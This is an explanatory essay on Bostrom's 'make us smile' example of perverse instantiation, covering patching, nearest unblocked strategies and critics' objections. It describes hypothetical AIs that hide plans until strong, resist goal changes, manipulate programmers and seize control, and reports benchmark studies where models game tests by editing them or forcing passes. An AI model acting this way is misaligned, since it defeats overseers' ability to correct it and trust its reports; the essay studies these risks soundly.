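# "Make us smile": Nick Bostrom's example of a goal fulfilled in the wrong way

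## What is the "make us smile" example, and what does it assume?

"Make us smile" is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what might follow if people built a machine far more intelligent than themselves. In the example, programmers want something pleasant and harmless, and they write it down as the machine's goal. The machine achieves what they wrote, but by a method that would horrify them. The example takes up a few lines of chapter 8 and is the first in a short series of goals that all go wrong in a similar way. Bostrom uses the series to argue that stating a safe goal for such a machine is much harder than it looks.

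### The sequence of goals

A person whose job was to make others smile would tell jokes or hand out presents. Bostrom's machine instead paralyzes "human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles". The AI prefers this method because, Bostrom writes, it "realizes the final goal to a greater degree" than the methods people normally use. Suppose the machine counts minutes of smiling. A very good comedian might get fifteen minutes out of an hour, while paralysis would get all sixty, even from people who are asleep or at a funeral.

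The obvious fix is to forbid that method, so the programmers change the goal to "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The AI then stimulates the part of the brain's motor cortex that sends commands to those muscles. This produces the same fixed smile, because the restriction rules out only one way of causing it.

Surgeons have done something like this on a very small scale. *Electric current stimulates laughter* (Fried, Wilson and colleagues, 1998) describes the case of a teenage girl with epilepsy. According to The Independent's *The secrets of mirth control*, the team applied current to 85 sites in her brain before her operation and found one area, about the size of a postage stamp, that made her laugh. A machine that counts smiles would score laughter the same whether or not the person felt mirth. *Laughter as a Subject and a Tool for Interdisciplinary Investigations*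 (Sugano, da Silva Costa and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that brain stimulation can produce both kinds of laughter.

People can smile without being happy, which is roughly why Bostrom drops behaviour as a target and turns to the goal "Make us happy". He grants, for the sake of argument, that the programmers can define happiness in terms a computer can use, though he considers this a difficult problem. The AI then implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. If the aim is as much pleasure as possible, a more efficient AI would copy human minds into a computer, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it endlessly on fast hardware. Bostrom notes that this meets the goal only if the copies still count as "us".

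The next two goals in the series concern the machine's own states. An AI whose goal is to avoid a bad conscience removes the part of itself that produces guilt. An AI whose goal is to maximise its future reward signal, the number that many machine-learning systems learn from, takes control of the signal and holds it at its maximum. Bostrom notes that this last goal is the one in the series that is easy to write in code.

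### Final goals and perverse instantiation

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, contrasts it with an instrumental goal, which serves some further goal. For example, a machine devoted to making paperclips might mine ore, but only to get raw material. For the machine in Bostrom's example, smiles are the final goal, and jokes are one possible means to them. If the machine finds a better means, it has no reason to keep telling jokes.

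Bostrom calls the resulting failure perverse instantiation. A superintelligence meets the criteria of its final goal, as the programmers wrote them, by a method that violates their intentions. The method is perverse only by human standards. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains why programmers would miss it. People have innate and learned filters that stop some options from occurring to them, so when they hear "make people smile" they think of jokes. A machine without those filters would consider all the options, and paralysis would rank near the top.

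In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner (2021) thinks we can't rely much on the word "intentions". The goal leaves open what counts as a smile, who "us" is, and whether the machine should maximise the number of smiles, their length or their intensity, so a machine might even produce smiling corpses. Wolf-Brenner compares the programmers to a vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning being vegetarian and gets ham and cheese. It would be odd to blame the cook. He also points out that people use AI because it finds solutions they had not thought of. When AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game astonished even its makers. They had not intended that move, which raises the question of whether it was a perverse instantiation.

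The AlphaGo case seems answerable, because Bostrom's definition requires a method that *violates* the programmers' intentions, and a brilliant legal move in a game they wanted to win does not. Wolf-Brenner himself suspects that the problem comes from treating "unintended" and "unanticipated" as the same thing. His sandwich example makes a fair point about blame, but Bostrom's argument does not need the machine to be at fault, since people would end up with paralysed faces even if the fault lay entirely in the programmers' wording.

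The idea is far older than computers. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, mentions the genies of folklore and King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. It also cites "With Folded Hands" (1947), Jack Williamson's story of robots that protect people so thoroughly that they leave them almost nothing to do, as an early version about artificial minds. One reader commented under the post that genies in stories often twist a wish on purpose to teach the wisher a lesson, whereas Bostrom's AI isn't trying to trick anybody. Bostrom's wording requires that the smiles be ours, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined a machine with the goal of maximising smiles that fills the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, as Petersen recounts.

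### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that the programmers set the machine's goal in advance and that the machine keeps it. Bostrom gives two reasons why high intelligence would not lead a machine to drop a silly goal. The first is his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a machine can be very skilled at these while its only final goal is to make people smile. The second reason is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, so it has reason to resist changes to them.

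Petersen challenges this assumption by arguing that even a goal as plain as maximising paperclips is badly underspecified. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold paper. Programmers cannot settle every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to learn its final goal. In Petersen's view, learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it, and that reasoning can bring in ethics. In Bostrom's example, the machine would have to work out what making us smile involves before pursuing that goal, and it might reason its way to something better than paralysis.

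Petersen says he is playing devil's advocate, and he claims only that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. The two agree on the need for learning. Bostrom retold the smile example in a 2015 TED talk (transcribed by Amara as *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*), where he called it "beyond hopeless" to spell out everything we care about in a programming language. He proposed an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what we value. The smile example is therefore best read as an argument against writing down a machine's goal and hoping that the description covers everything.

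The example depends even more on maximisation. Bostrom has in mind an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, here according to how much smiling it contains. For every plan it considers, the agent multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability that the plan leads there, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. It therefore rejects a plan that works fairly well if it finds a better one. Suffering doesn't count against a plan unless the utility function includes it. Bostrom's moral in the TED talk was that anyone who builds a powerful process to maximise an objective should make sure the objective includes everything they care about.

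In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one reader objected that people do not decide like this. They satisfice, to use the economist Herbert Simon's term, which means they take the first option that is good enough. The same reader thought that no sensible designer would reduce all of a mind's concerns to a single function. Another replied that human minds are messy because natural selection shaped them, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it one utility function.

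Bostrom himself considers satisficing, using paperclips as his example. Suppose that an AI stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. The first such plan may not look sensible to a human, and it could be the same plan a maximiser would have chosen. This is true, but it is weaker than his conclusion about maximisers. A maximiser that can paralyse every face will do so unless it finds a plan that scores higher, whereas a satisficer that needs only a reasonable amount of smiling could stop at paralysis or at jokes, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show how likely each outcome is.

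The example also assumes that the AI is able to paralyse every human face into a grin. Nobody can do that today, and an AI that can't either will have to use other methods. In the talk, Bostrom says that while the AI is weak, it does useful or amusing things that make its user smile. It finds that taking control of the world and putting electrodes into people's faces would work better only when it becomes superintelligent. The goal is the same throughout, but its flaw doesn't show until the AI has the power to exploit it. Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is more powerful.

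People would try to switch off even a very able machine once the first faces froze. The example therefore also assumes that the machine has a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He argues that whether an AI could gain such a lead depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He compares possible takeoff speeds with six technology races of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, in which the first country led the second by between about one month and about sixty. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before its nearest rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and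 none might get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely but did not exclude a slow one. In a slow takeoff, rivals and governments would be able to stop a machine that started freezing faces.

### Why Bostrom calls the failure malignant

Most failed AI projects do no lasting harm, because the money runs out or the system never becomes clever enough. Bostrom calls these failures benign and expects many of them. A malignant failure causes an existential catastrophe and leaves nobody able to try again, so there can be at most one. Engineers usually make things safe by studying the last accident and correcting the design, but they couldn't do that after a malignant failure. A malignant failure also requires a great deal of success, because only a project that got nearly everything right could build a machine powerful enough to cause one.

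*Superintelligence 12* describes malignant failure as human extinction, which is too narrow, because everyone in the smile example may still be alive. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, and people whose faces are locked in a grin, under the control of a machine nobody can remove, have lost that potential.

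Bostrom says in the book that these cases are only illustrations. In the TED talk, he calls them "cartoon examples" and adds that things presumably won't go wrong in these particular ways. He argues that if somebody proposes a new goal and nobody can see how it might go wrong, we should assume that it has a perverse instantiation and search harder. If we still find nothing, he thinks we should remain worried, because a superintelligence could find what we missed.

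Danaher, in his IEET commentary, is unsure what to make of this reasoning. He writes that Bostrom seems to treat the risk as significant however far-fetched the possibilities become, and that it is hard to know what standard of plausibility to apply to a machine nobody has seen. Outlandish outcomes may or may not become probable once such a machine exists. His worry is reasonable, since an argument is difficult to test if finding a flaw and failing to find one are both grounds for concern. But Bostrom allows that a safe goal may exist, and claims only that it is much easier to convince yourself you have found one than to find it.

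## Why does ruling out one bad solution lead to another?

A maximising agent gives every available plan a score, U, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Programmers who dislike that plan can remove some plans from the list or subtract a penalty from their scores. Either way, the other plans keep their scores, and the agent carries out whichever plan on the list now scores highest.

Suppose a machine has to choose one of four plans, and its score is hours of smiling per person per day. The numbers here are invented.

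| Plan | Score (hours of smiling) | Do people want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed facial muscles | 24 | No |
| Stimulation of the motor cortex | 23 | No |
| Electrodes in the pleasure centres | 20 | No |
| Good company | 1 | Yes |

The machine uses only the middle column. Without a patch, it paralyses everybody's face. If the programmers forbid that, it stimulates the motor cortex and loses only an hour of smiling. If they forbid that too, it turns to pleasure electrodes. It chooses good company only after they have excluded all three. Adding two of the three patches doesn't give people two-thirds of what they want, because the machine then uses electrodes. Danaher's IEET commentary quotes Yudkowsky's similar point that dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly won't connect you to somebody who is 90% similar to him.

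In general, a patched maximiser behaves acceptably only if the patches cover every bad plan that outscores the best good one. Bad plans with lower scores don't need patches. For example, the machine won't frighten people into half an hour of nervous grinning, because good company already scores higher. Penalties also have to be big enough. A penalty of 10 hours on each of the three bad plans leaves them with 14, 13 and 10, so the machine still paralyses faces. The penalty would have to exceed 23 hours to push paralysis below good company.

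Ruling out every bad plan is easy when the whole list fits in a table. The programmers of a superintelligence would not have the whole list, and the machine could add to it. If it invented a virus that left people grinning for 15 hours a day, it would choose the virus even with all three patches in place. The gap between good company and the highest-scoring plan also matters. If good company produced 23.5 hours of smiling a day, one patch would be enough. It produces 1, so every plan that scores between 1 and 24 and that people would hate has to be ruled out, either by its own patch or by a broader one.

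### What "directly" has to do

Bostrom's programmers forbid the machine to interfere *directly* with our facial muscles. They need the word "directly" to allow jokes, which move facial muscles too. When somebody finds a joke funny, the brain sends a signal down the facial nerves, and the muscles pull up the corners of the mouth. If the programmers banned all involvement of the muscles, the goal would be unattainable, unless a face that the machine had stitched into a grin counted as smiling.

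A ban on directly interfering with our facial muscles allows jokes, but it also allows an electrode in the motor cortex. Both affect the face through nerves, so if "directly" means acting on the muscles themselves, neither method is direct. The programmers could extend the ban to the nerves, then to the motor cortex, and finally to the whole brain. But a joke changes the brain of anyone who understands it, so the ban would then rule out jokes too. To allow them, the programmers would have to write "without directly interfering with our brains", and they would again need to define "directly".

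People care about why somebody smiles. They want the smile to come from something funny, or from seeing a friend walk in. The patch refers to a mechanism instead, and wanted and unwanted smiles share most of their mechanism. A goal such as "make us smile because we are amused" would be better, since it excludes both paralysis and motor stimulation. It would still allow a drug that makes everything seem hilarious, so the programmers would then have to state which causes of amusement are acceptable. That is already part of value specification, the problem of stating which outcomes are good and which are bad in a form a machine can use, and the patch was supposed to spare them that work.

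### The nearest unblocked strategy

The general name for this pattern is "nearest unblocked strategy", from an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI that aims at human happiness, defined in terms of people's brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers are encouraged and give it more computing power. The AI then understands enough of the world to consider heroin, and starts planning to give it to people.

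The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 units of utility for any event in which the AI gives people heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers researching a new one. They define a category that covers all psychoactive drugs the AI might forcibly administer, so it plans to build a separate machine to administer them. When they rule that out, it plans to pay humans to do it. Then it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After the programmers penalise persuading people to take drugs, the AI goes back to the landladies and all seems well. But it keeps getting more intelligent, until nobody can edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter human brains to produce huge amounts of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies.

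In Arbital's notation, the AI has the goal Uᵢ in round i, and its best attainable plan is Xᵢ, which people find undesirable. The programmers add a penalty, Pᵢ, to exclude that plan. This gives the AI a new goal, Uᵢ₊₁, and for a while it chooses an acceptable plan. Then it becomes able to consider more plans. Its new best plan, Xᵢ₊₁, closely resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape Pᵢ, so the programmers need another penalty, Pᵢ₊₁. The period of acceptable behavior between rounds is dangerous because the programmers can't tell from it whether the patch has solved the problem or the AI hasn't found the next plan yet.

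The agent picks the highest-scoring plan still allowed, so "nearest" is a prediction that this plan will resemble the forbidden one. It often does, because whatever made heroin score well is also true of cocaine. But it doesn't have to, since the pleasure electrodes in the table above have little in common with a paralysed face.

Arbital gives three preconditions for this problem. First, the agent must choose plans for their consequences, or run some other search that can find a similar solution when we block one. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar solutions. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because we can inspect the whole board and see that no other square is almost the centre. Third, the agent must lack an exact account of what we value in that domain. Chess is too rich for people to list every good move, but chess programs don't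 need endless patches because the rules define winning exactly, whereas no exact definition exists for a good human life.

Something similar happened with a real program in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that warships could serve as fuel tenders and swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. The game was a small invented world, and the organisers had written its rules themselves.

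### Why the next plan is also extreme

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky explains why we shouldn't expect blocking paralysis to lead to a tolerable, if slightly odd, solution. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the best-scoring plan to lie at an extreme of the range of possible plans. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that when an optimiser maximises some features of a solution, it tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. Frowning and chewing take time away from smiling, and the score contains no term for either, so the best-scoring face smiles 24 hours a day and can't frown or chew.

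The problem comes partly from the vagueness of the word "smile" and partly from maximising. A machine that picked at random among everything that might count as a smile would sometimes pick an ordinary one, but a maximiser picks whichever reading allows the largest total. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, had suggested training an AI on pictures of smiling people so that it would aim at human happiness, and Yudkowsky replied with the example of the molecular smiley faces. They are tiny because the goal is to make as many faces as possible, and smaller faces leave room for more.

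A patch rules out one extreme solution, but the agent's goal still favours extreme solutions. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. Its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build more agents, and the workshop floods again.

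### Where the argument weakens

All this assumes that the agent searches every option it can think of for the one that scores highest. The programmers could instead restrict it to a list of permitted methods, such as telling jokes and bringing friends together. Arbital recommends a similar approach. If the programmers forget to list a good method, the machine won't use it, which is safer than forgetting to ban a method that may be disastrous. The permitted categories must still be defined carefully, since a maximiser restricted to jokes might tell them all night to people who want to sleep.

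Asking for less still leaves extreme plans possible, though not certain, as with Bostrom's satisficing paperclip-maker. In another example, from Yudkowsky, an agent scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent could still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. Even if it accepts any plan with a chance of success above 99.9%, one of the agent's internal steps might favour flooding the room for an unrelated reason, such as saving disk space.

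An agent could also treat patches as evidence of what people want. After people forbid paralysis, motor stimulation and pleasure electrodes, it might look for what the three have in common and infer that people don't want anyone to bypass their reasons for smiling. It might then drop the virus without being told to. People learn rules this way. A child scolded for drawing on the kitchen wall doesn't usually conclude that drawing on the hall wall is fine. For such an agent, each patch would rule out more than one plan, so the sequence of patches could end.

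According to Arbital, a handful of examples probably wouldn't be enough. The single word "poisonous" covers a very complicated set of molecules, and the set covered by "low-value" might be even more complicated. The same three patches also fit a different rule equally well, which is to avoid plans that the programmers notice and dislike. An agent that learned this rule would get better at hiding its plans or managing the programmers. So learning from patches can defeat the argument only if the agent generalises from them roughly as we would and cares about the rule it has learned, and the patches alone can't guarantee either.

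The remaining way to avoid disaster is for people to correct the machine between rounds. If the machine had to describe each of the four plans and wait for approval, the programmers could reject the first three, and it would arrive at good company without freezing anyone's face. The mechanism would be the same as before, but each failure would lead only to another conversation. Arbital concedes that its own story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with people, didn't deceive them and let them edit its goal, though it advises against relying on this. The heroin story turns bad when people can no longer edit the goal, and Bostrom's argument similarly depends on the premise that there is no second try. Patching fails catastrophically only if that premise also holds.

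A reader named Paul, commenting under the Arbital article, accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid explicit goals altogether. According to the reply, the disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. That seems to me to be the crux, and analysing patches can't settle it.

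### Added prohibitions in practice

Developers write ad hoc prohibitions in the prompts they give to language models. A prohibition in a maximiser's goal helps determine the score, so the maximiser never breaks it. A language model, by contrast, has learned from training how to respond to instructions, and it may ignore a prompt or infer more from it than it states. Experiments with prompts can therefore show whether bans leave workarounds in practice, but not what an ideal maximiser would do.

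In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. No honest solution could pass, so any model that passed had cheated. They compared four prompts on the simpler set of 103 tasks. All four told the model not to modify the tests. With the two loosest prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt also told the models to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to adapt their code to pass it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated in 33% of tasks.

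Wording helped much less on the other set, which came from real software projects with many files. Replacing a looser prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50%. The Claude models that cheated mostly edited the tests, which is plain disobedience of a kind Bostrom's machine never commits. Other methods obeyed the literal wording of the ban. GPT-5, for example, wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Zhong and colleagues also made the test files read-only, which is closer to a true patch because it removes the option of editing them. This stopped the editing, but workarounds like GPT-5's remained possible. Letting models flag a task for human attention and stop helped some of them more. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus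 4.1's changed much less.

Newer models differ sharply. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used the same design with 20 small tasks. They told each model that passing all the tests meant acceptance and that it must not modify the test file. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never modified the test file either, but in 103 of 120 attempts it rewrote its solution to satisfy the bad test. This resembles a nearest unblocked strategy, but every model received the ban, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have edited the file without it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) did include a condition with no ban, using cybersecurity puzzles. The strictest prompt cut attempts to cheat from 33.0% of tasks to 8.5%, while seven models took up a kind of cheating they had not used before.

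Ozer and Nti then added an instruction that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. They told the models to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and that this was an acceptable outcome. The cheating stopped, with no cases in 280 attempts across seven models. However, the analysis was exploratory and the tasks were small. The instruction also combined a further ban with a statement of what the developers wanted, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

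## Would a superintelligent system not know what we meant?

An obvious objection to the smile example is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also know that people who ask for smiles don't want paralysed faces. The objection is older than Bostrom's book. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a version of it against Yudkowsky in a dispute that lasted years.

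### The galaxy of smiley faces

In 2001 Hibbard proposed starting with simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability into more intelligent machines as the basis of their values, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that a drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

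Hibbard (2003), in a message to the SL4 mailing list, answered that intelligence consists of a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions, and that an intelligent machine's model would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. He compared the machine to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later for much more. He himself loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound. If a machine's reward depended on the sound alone, the tape recording would earn that reward, and a richer model of the world would only help the machine discover this.

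By 2006 Yudkowsky had drafted a book chapter in which Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called this contradictory, since it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. In a message to the same list that June, he pressed Yudkowsky to say whether the alleged failure was one of intelligence or of friendliness. If it was friendliness, he wanted a harder test case, in which the machine recognised emotions as accurately as any human and kept relearning them. The machine would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, a patch to remove any motive for killing unhappy people.

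Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that training examples don't determine which concept a machine learns. Suppose engineers show a machine three smiles, with some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as counterexamples, and it later encounters a molecular smiley face. The examples fit both a concept that includes the smiley and one that excludes it. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and every way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept. Yudkowsky thought the right answer seemed obvious to Hibbard only because Hibbard used his own values to reject the smiley.

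This removes the contradiction. One part of the machine, trained early, could score smiles, while another, developed later, understood the world. The machine could then know that no human would call the smiley a smile and still receive its reward for making one. Hibbard reasonably replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human at judging faces. A child learning the word "smile" faces the same huge number of possible concepts and usually learns the right one, so that number doesn't show that Hibbard was wrong.

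However, Yudkowsky added that even a perfect recogniser wouldn't help. Once the machine was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. Hibbard had changed his proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would shape the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

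Bostrom's version of the smile example also avoids Hibbard's objection. The paralysed faces are real human faces, so a machine that never confuses a person with a smiley can still produce them.

Hibbard (2012) conceded a different error in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. By then his proposed goal was people's long-term life satisfaction, and he wrote that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley argument moot after this admission. People whose brains the AI had altered to be content with very little would really be content, so the new error doesn't depend on the machine mistaking anything for a human. That makes it much closer to Bostrom's example.

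### Machines that had learned what faces look like

Hibbard's point about recognition came up again in a later form when computers could generate convincing photographs of people who don't exist. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists possible gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. One gap concerns Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He had argued that a goal leaving out just one thing people care about, such as avoiding boredom, might lead to a single perfect moment repeated for ever.

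Grace replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but the image models of the time almost never left out the nose. She shows eight generated faces without picking the best, though she admits to having once seen one made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes. Grace thinks that if an AI learned her values as well as these models had learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

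Defenders of the older argument answered that an image generator makes something that resembles its training photographs, whereas a maximiser would search every possible image for the one its face detector rated highest. That image might not look human at all. This is right about maximisers, but it doesn't refute Grace's point, because the image generators used a learned concept without maximising it. The exchange took place in 2022, and the evidence on how well machines learn human concepts now comes largely from language models. Knowing what faces look like also wouldn't be enough to stop a machine from paralysing them, since a paralysed face still looks like a face. The machine would have to learn what people value in a smile, and act on it.

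### Bostrom's answer

Bostrom raises this objection himself, just after he imagines digital minds replaying one drugged minute for ever. He accepts that a superintelligent AI may know that we didn't mean this, but its aim is to make us happy, "not to do what the programmers meant". *Superintelligence 12* applies the same answer to smiles. Similarly, a tax adviser can know exactly what a legislature meant by a deduction and still use the loophole.

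Bostrom suggests that the machine might find out what the programmers meant only so that it could pretend to care about it, which would make them less likely to switch it off or change its goal. For example, an AI that aims to make a project's sponsor happy may work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable than being helpful. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea until it is. Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its real goal once it is strong. An AI that understood people well would be better at hiding its plans from them.

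Defenders of this answer have a slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care." They argue that if programmers want the machine to work out what they meant once it is clever enough, and then adopt that as its goal, they have to write this order while the machine is still too simple to understand it. They must therefore specify, in terms the machine can already use, what counts as their meaning and what counts as adopting it. If they get this slightly wrong, the machine will later understand the mistake perfectly but have no reason to correct it. Getting it right would mean solving the problem themselves, before the superintelligence could help.

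### Would an intelligent machine doubt its own goal?

Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, thinks a machine that behaved like this could not be superintelligent. His main example is an AI that tries to make humans happy and decides to put everybody on a dopamine drip. It goes ahead even though people protest, it knows that its concepts are imprecise and its reasoning can go wrong, and it has overwhelming evidence that the plan comes from a programming error. Loosemore attributes this to a "doctrine of logical infallibility", a built-in rule that the machine's conclusions stand whatever the evidence. He considers it incoherent for a machine to know that it is fallible and act as though it weren't. He adds that a machine that ignores evidence here has probably done so throughout its development, so it would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

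I don't think this argument works against Bostrom's machine. The protests are evidence that people hate having their faces paralysed and that the programmers chose their words badly. The machine can revise its beliefs to include both facts, but neither implies that paralysis would produce less smiling, and the machine chooses plans only by how much smiling they produce. A fixed goal doesn't prevent a machine from learning, either. A chess program can become extremely good at chess without ever reconsidering whether to aim for checkmate.

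Loosemore is more persuasive about design. He proposes code that checks the machine's plans against what the programmers now say they intended. By his account, Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine might rewire its programmers' brains to make them satisfied with its code. Loosemore asks why the machine didn't check with them before the rewiring. His reply succeeds if every plan needs approval, because the rewiring would need it too. Yudkowsky's warning applies to a machine that treats approval as a quantity to maximise. But Loosemore seems too confident when he calls the necessary change trivial, because somebody would still have to define approval so that the machine couldn't get it by lying or making threats.

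Loosemore also doubts that anyone can build a superintelligence around explicit goal statements. He prefers a system in which many weak constraints act together, so that no single statement can make the whole system go wrong. He argues that about seven billion people already work this way, while no system built around goal statements has reached human-level intelligence. That is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence must be a maximiser. He also expects even a badly designed machine to notice its inconsistency and recommend its own redesign, but the machine in Bostrom's example is consistent and has a goal that we dislike.

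### Does a vague goal have to be interpreted?

Petersen bases his argument on the vagueness of goals, which he thinks a machine would have to resolve by learning. He admits that learning a final goal sounds impossible. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from some deeper goal, which was already the real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. He answers that a machine could learn its final goal by seeking coherence. People who want to be happy, for example, have to work out what happiness involves by adjusting their beliefs, plans and wishes until these fit together. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he has improved.

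Petersen then argues that coherence would lead a machine towards its designers' intentions. Software can easily copy and split itself, so a machine planning for the future can't draw a sharp line between its later self and a separate successor with the same goals. Looking back, it would see its designers as predecessors in the same chain. It could guess why they wanted paperclips, and would therefore make useful ones. For similar reasons, it would find no sharp line between its designers' goals and everybody else's, and Petersen thinks that making all these goals cohere is plausibly ethical reasoning.

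Bostrom's answer seems strongest against Petersen's step back to the designers, which Petersen describes as his own addition. A machine can know why its designers wanted smiles without wanting them for that reason, and its plans can still be coherent. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

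He also allows for an exception, conceding that programmers might be able to specify a simple goal exactly and that "we would still be in serious trouble" if they did. The smile example could be such a case. "Make us smile" is vague, but programmers who had to turn it into code might well choose something measurable, such as the number of minutes the corners of a person's mouth stay raised. The machine would then have much less to interpret, and paralysis would satisfy the goal perfectly.

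### Davis's admirable dead people

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty of giving a machine ethics. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book, Davis argues that understanding ethics as people now understand it is one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom assumes that his superintelligence would be very good at manipulating people, which requires knowing what they consider moral. Davis finds it hard to see why getting a machine to follow human morality should be technically difficult if the machine can understand it.

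Davis's remedy is to choose a group of admirable dead people whose biographies the machine has read, and to instruct it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He picks dead people because Bostrom would predict that the machine would manipulate the preferences of living ones. He intends the rule only as a minimum standard that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving us. He would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that looked for a better morality than ours, since it might conclude that it should replace us with a worthier species.

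Davis's rule does much better than the patch in Bostrom's example. If Abraham Lincoln were in the group, he would surely have disapproved of paralysing people's faces or putting electrodes in their motor cortex or pleasure centres, and nobody would need to think of these plans in advance. But the rule works only if the machine interprets it as Davis intended. It doesn't specify whether Lincoln judges a plan when he first hears it or after a superhumanly persuasive explanation, and a maximiser would favour the reading that allowed more smiling. Davis concedes that his rule can't be used until machines have very powerful understanding, but replies that this is true of all Bostrom's solutions.

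The larger problem is that understanding morality doesn't guarantee following it. Con men understand their victims' morality well enough to exploit it. Davis's example of a skilled manipulator therefore supports Bostrom's answer at least as well as it supports Davis's.

### A formula or an instruction

Bostrom and his critics disagree about what kind of thing the goal is. Bostrom's machine has a fixed formula, and what its programmers intended when they wrote it doesn't affect the score. His critics mostly picture a machine that treats its goal as an instruction to interpret, so when someone asks for smiles, it has to work out what they wanted.

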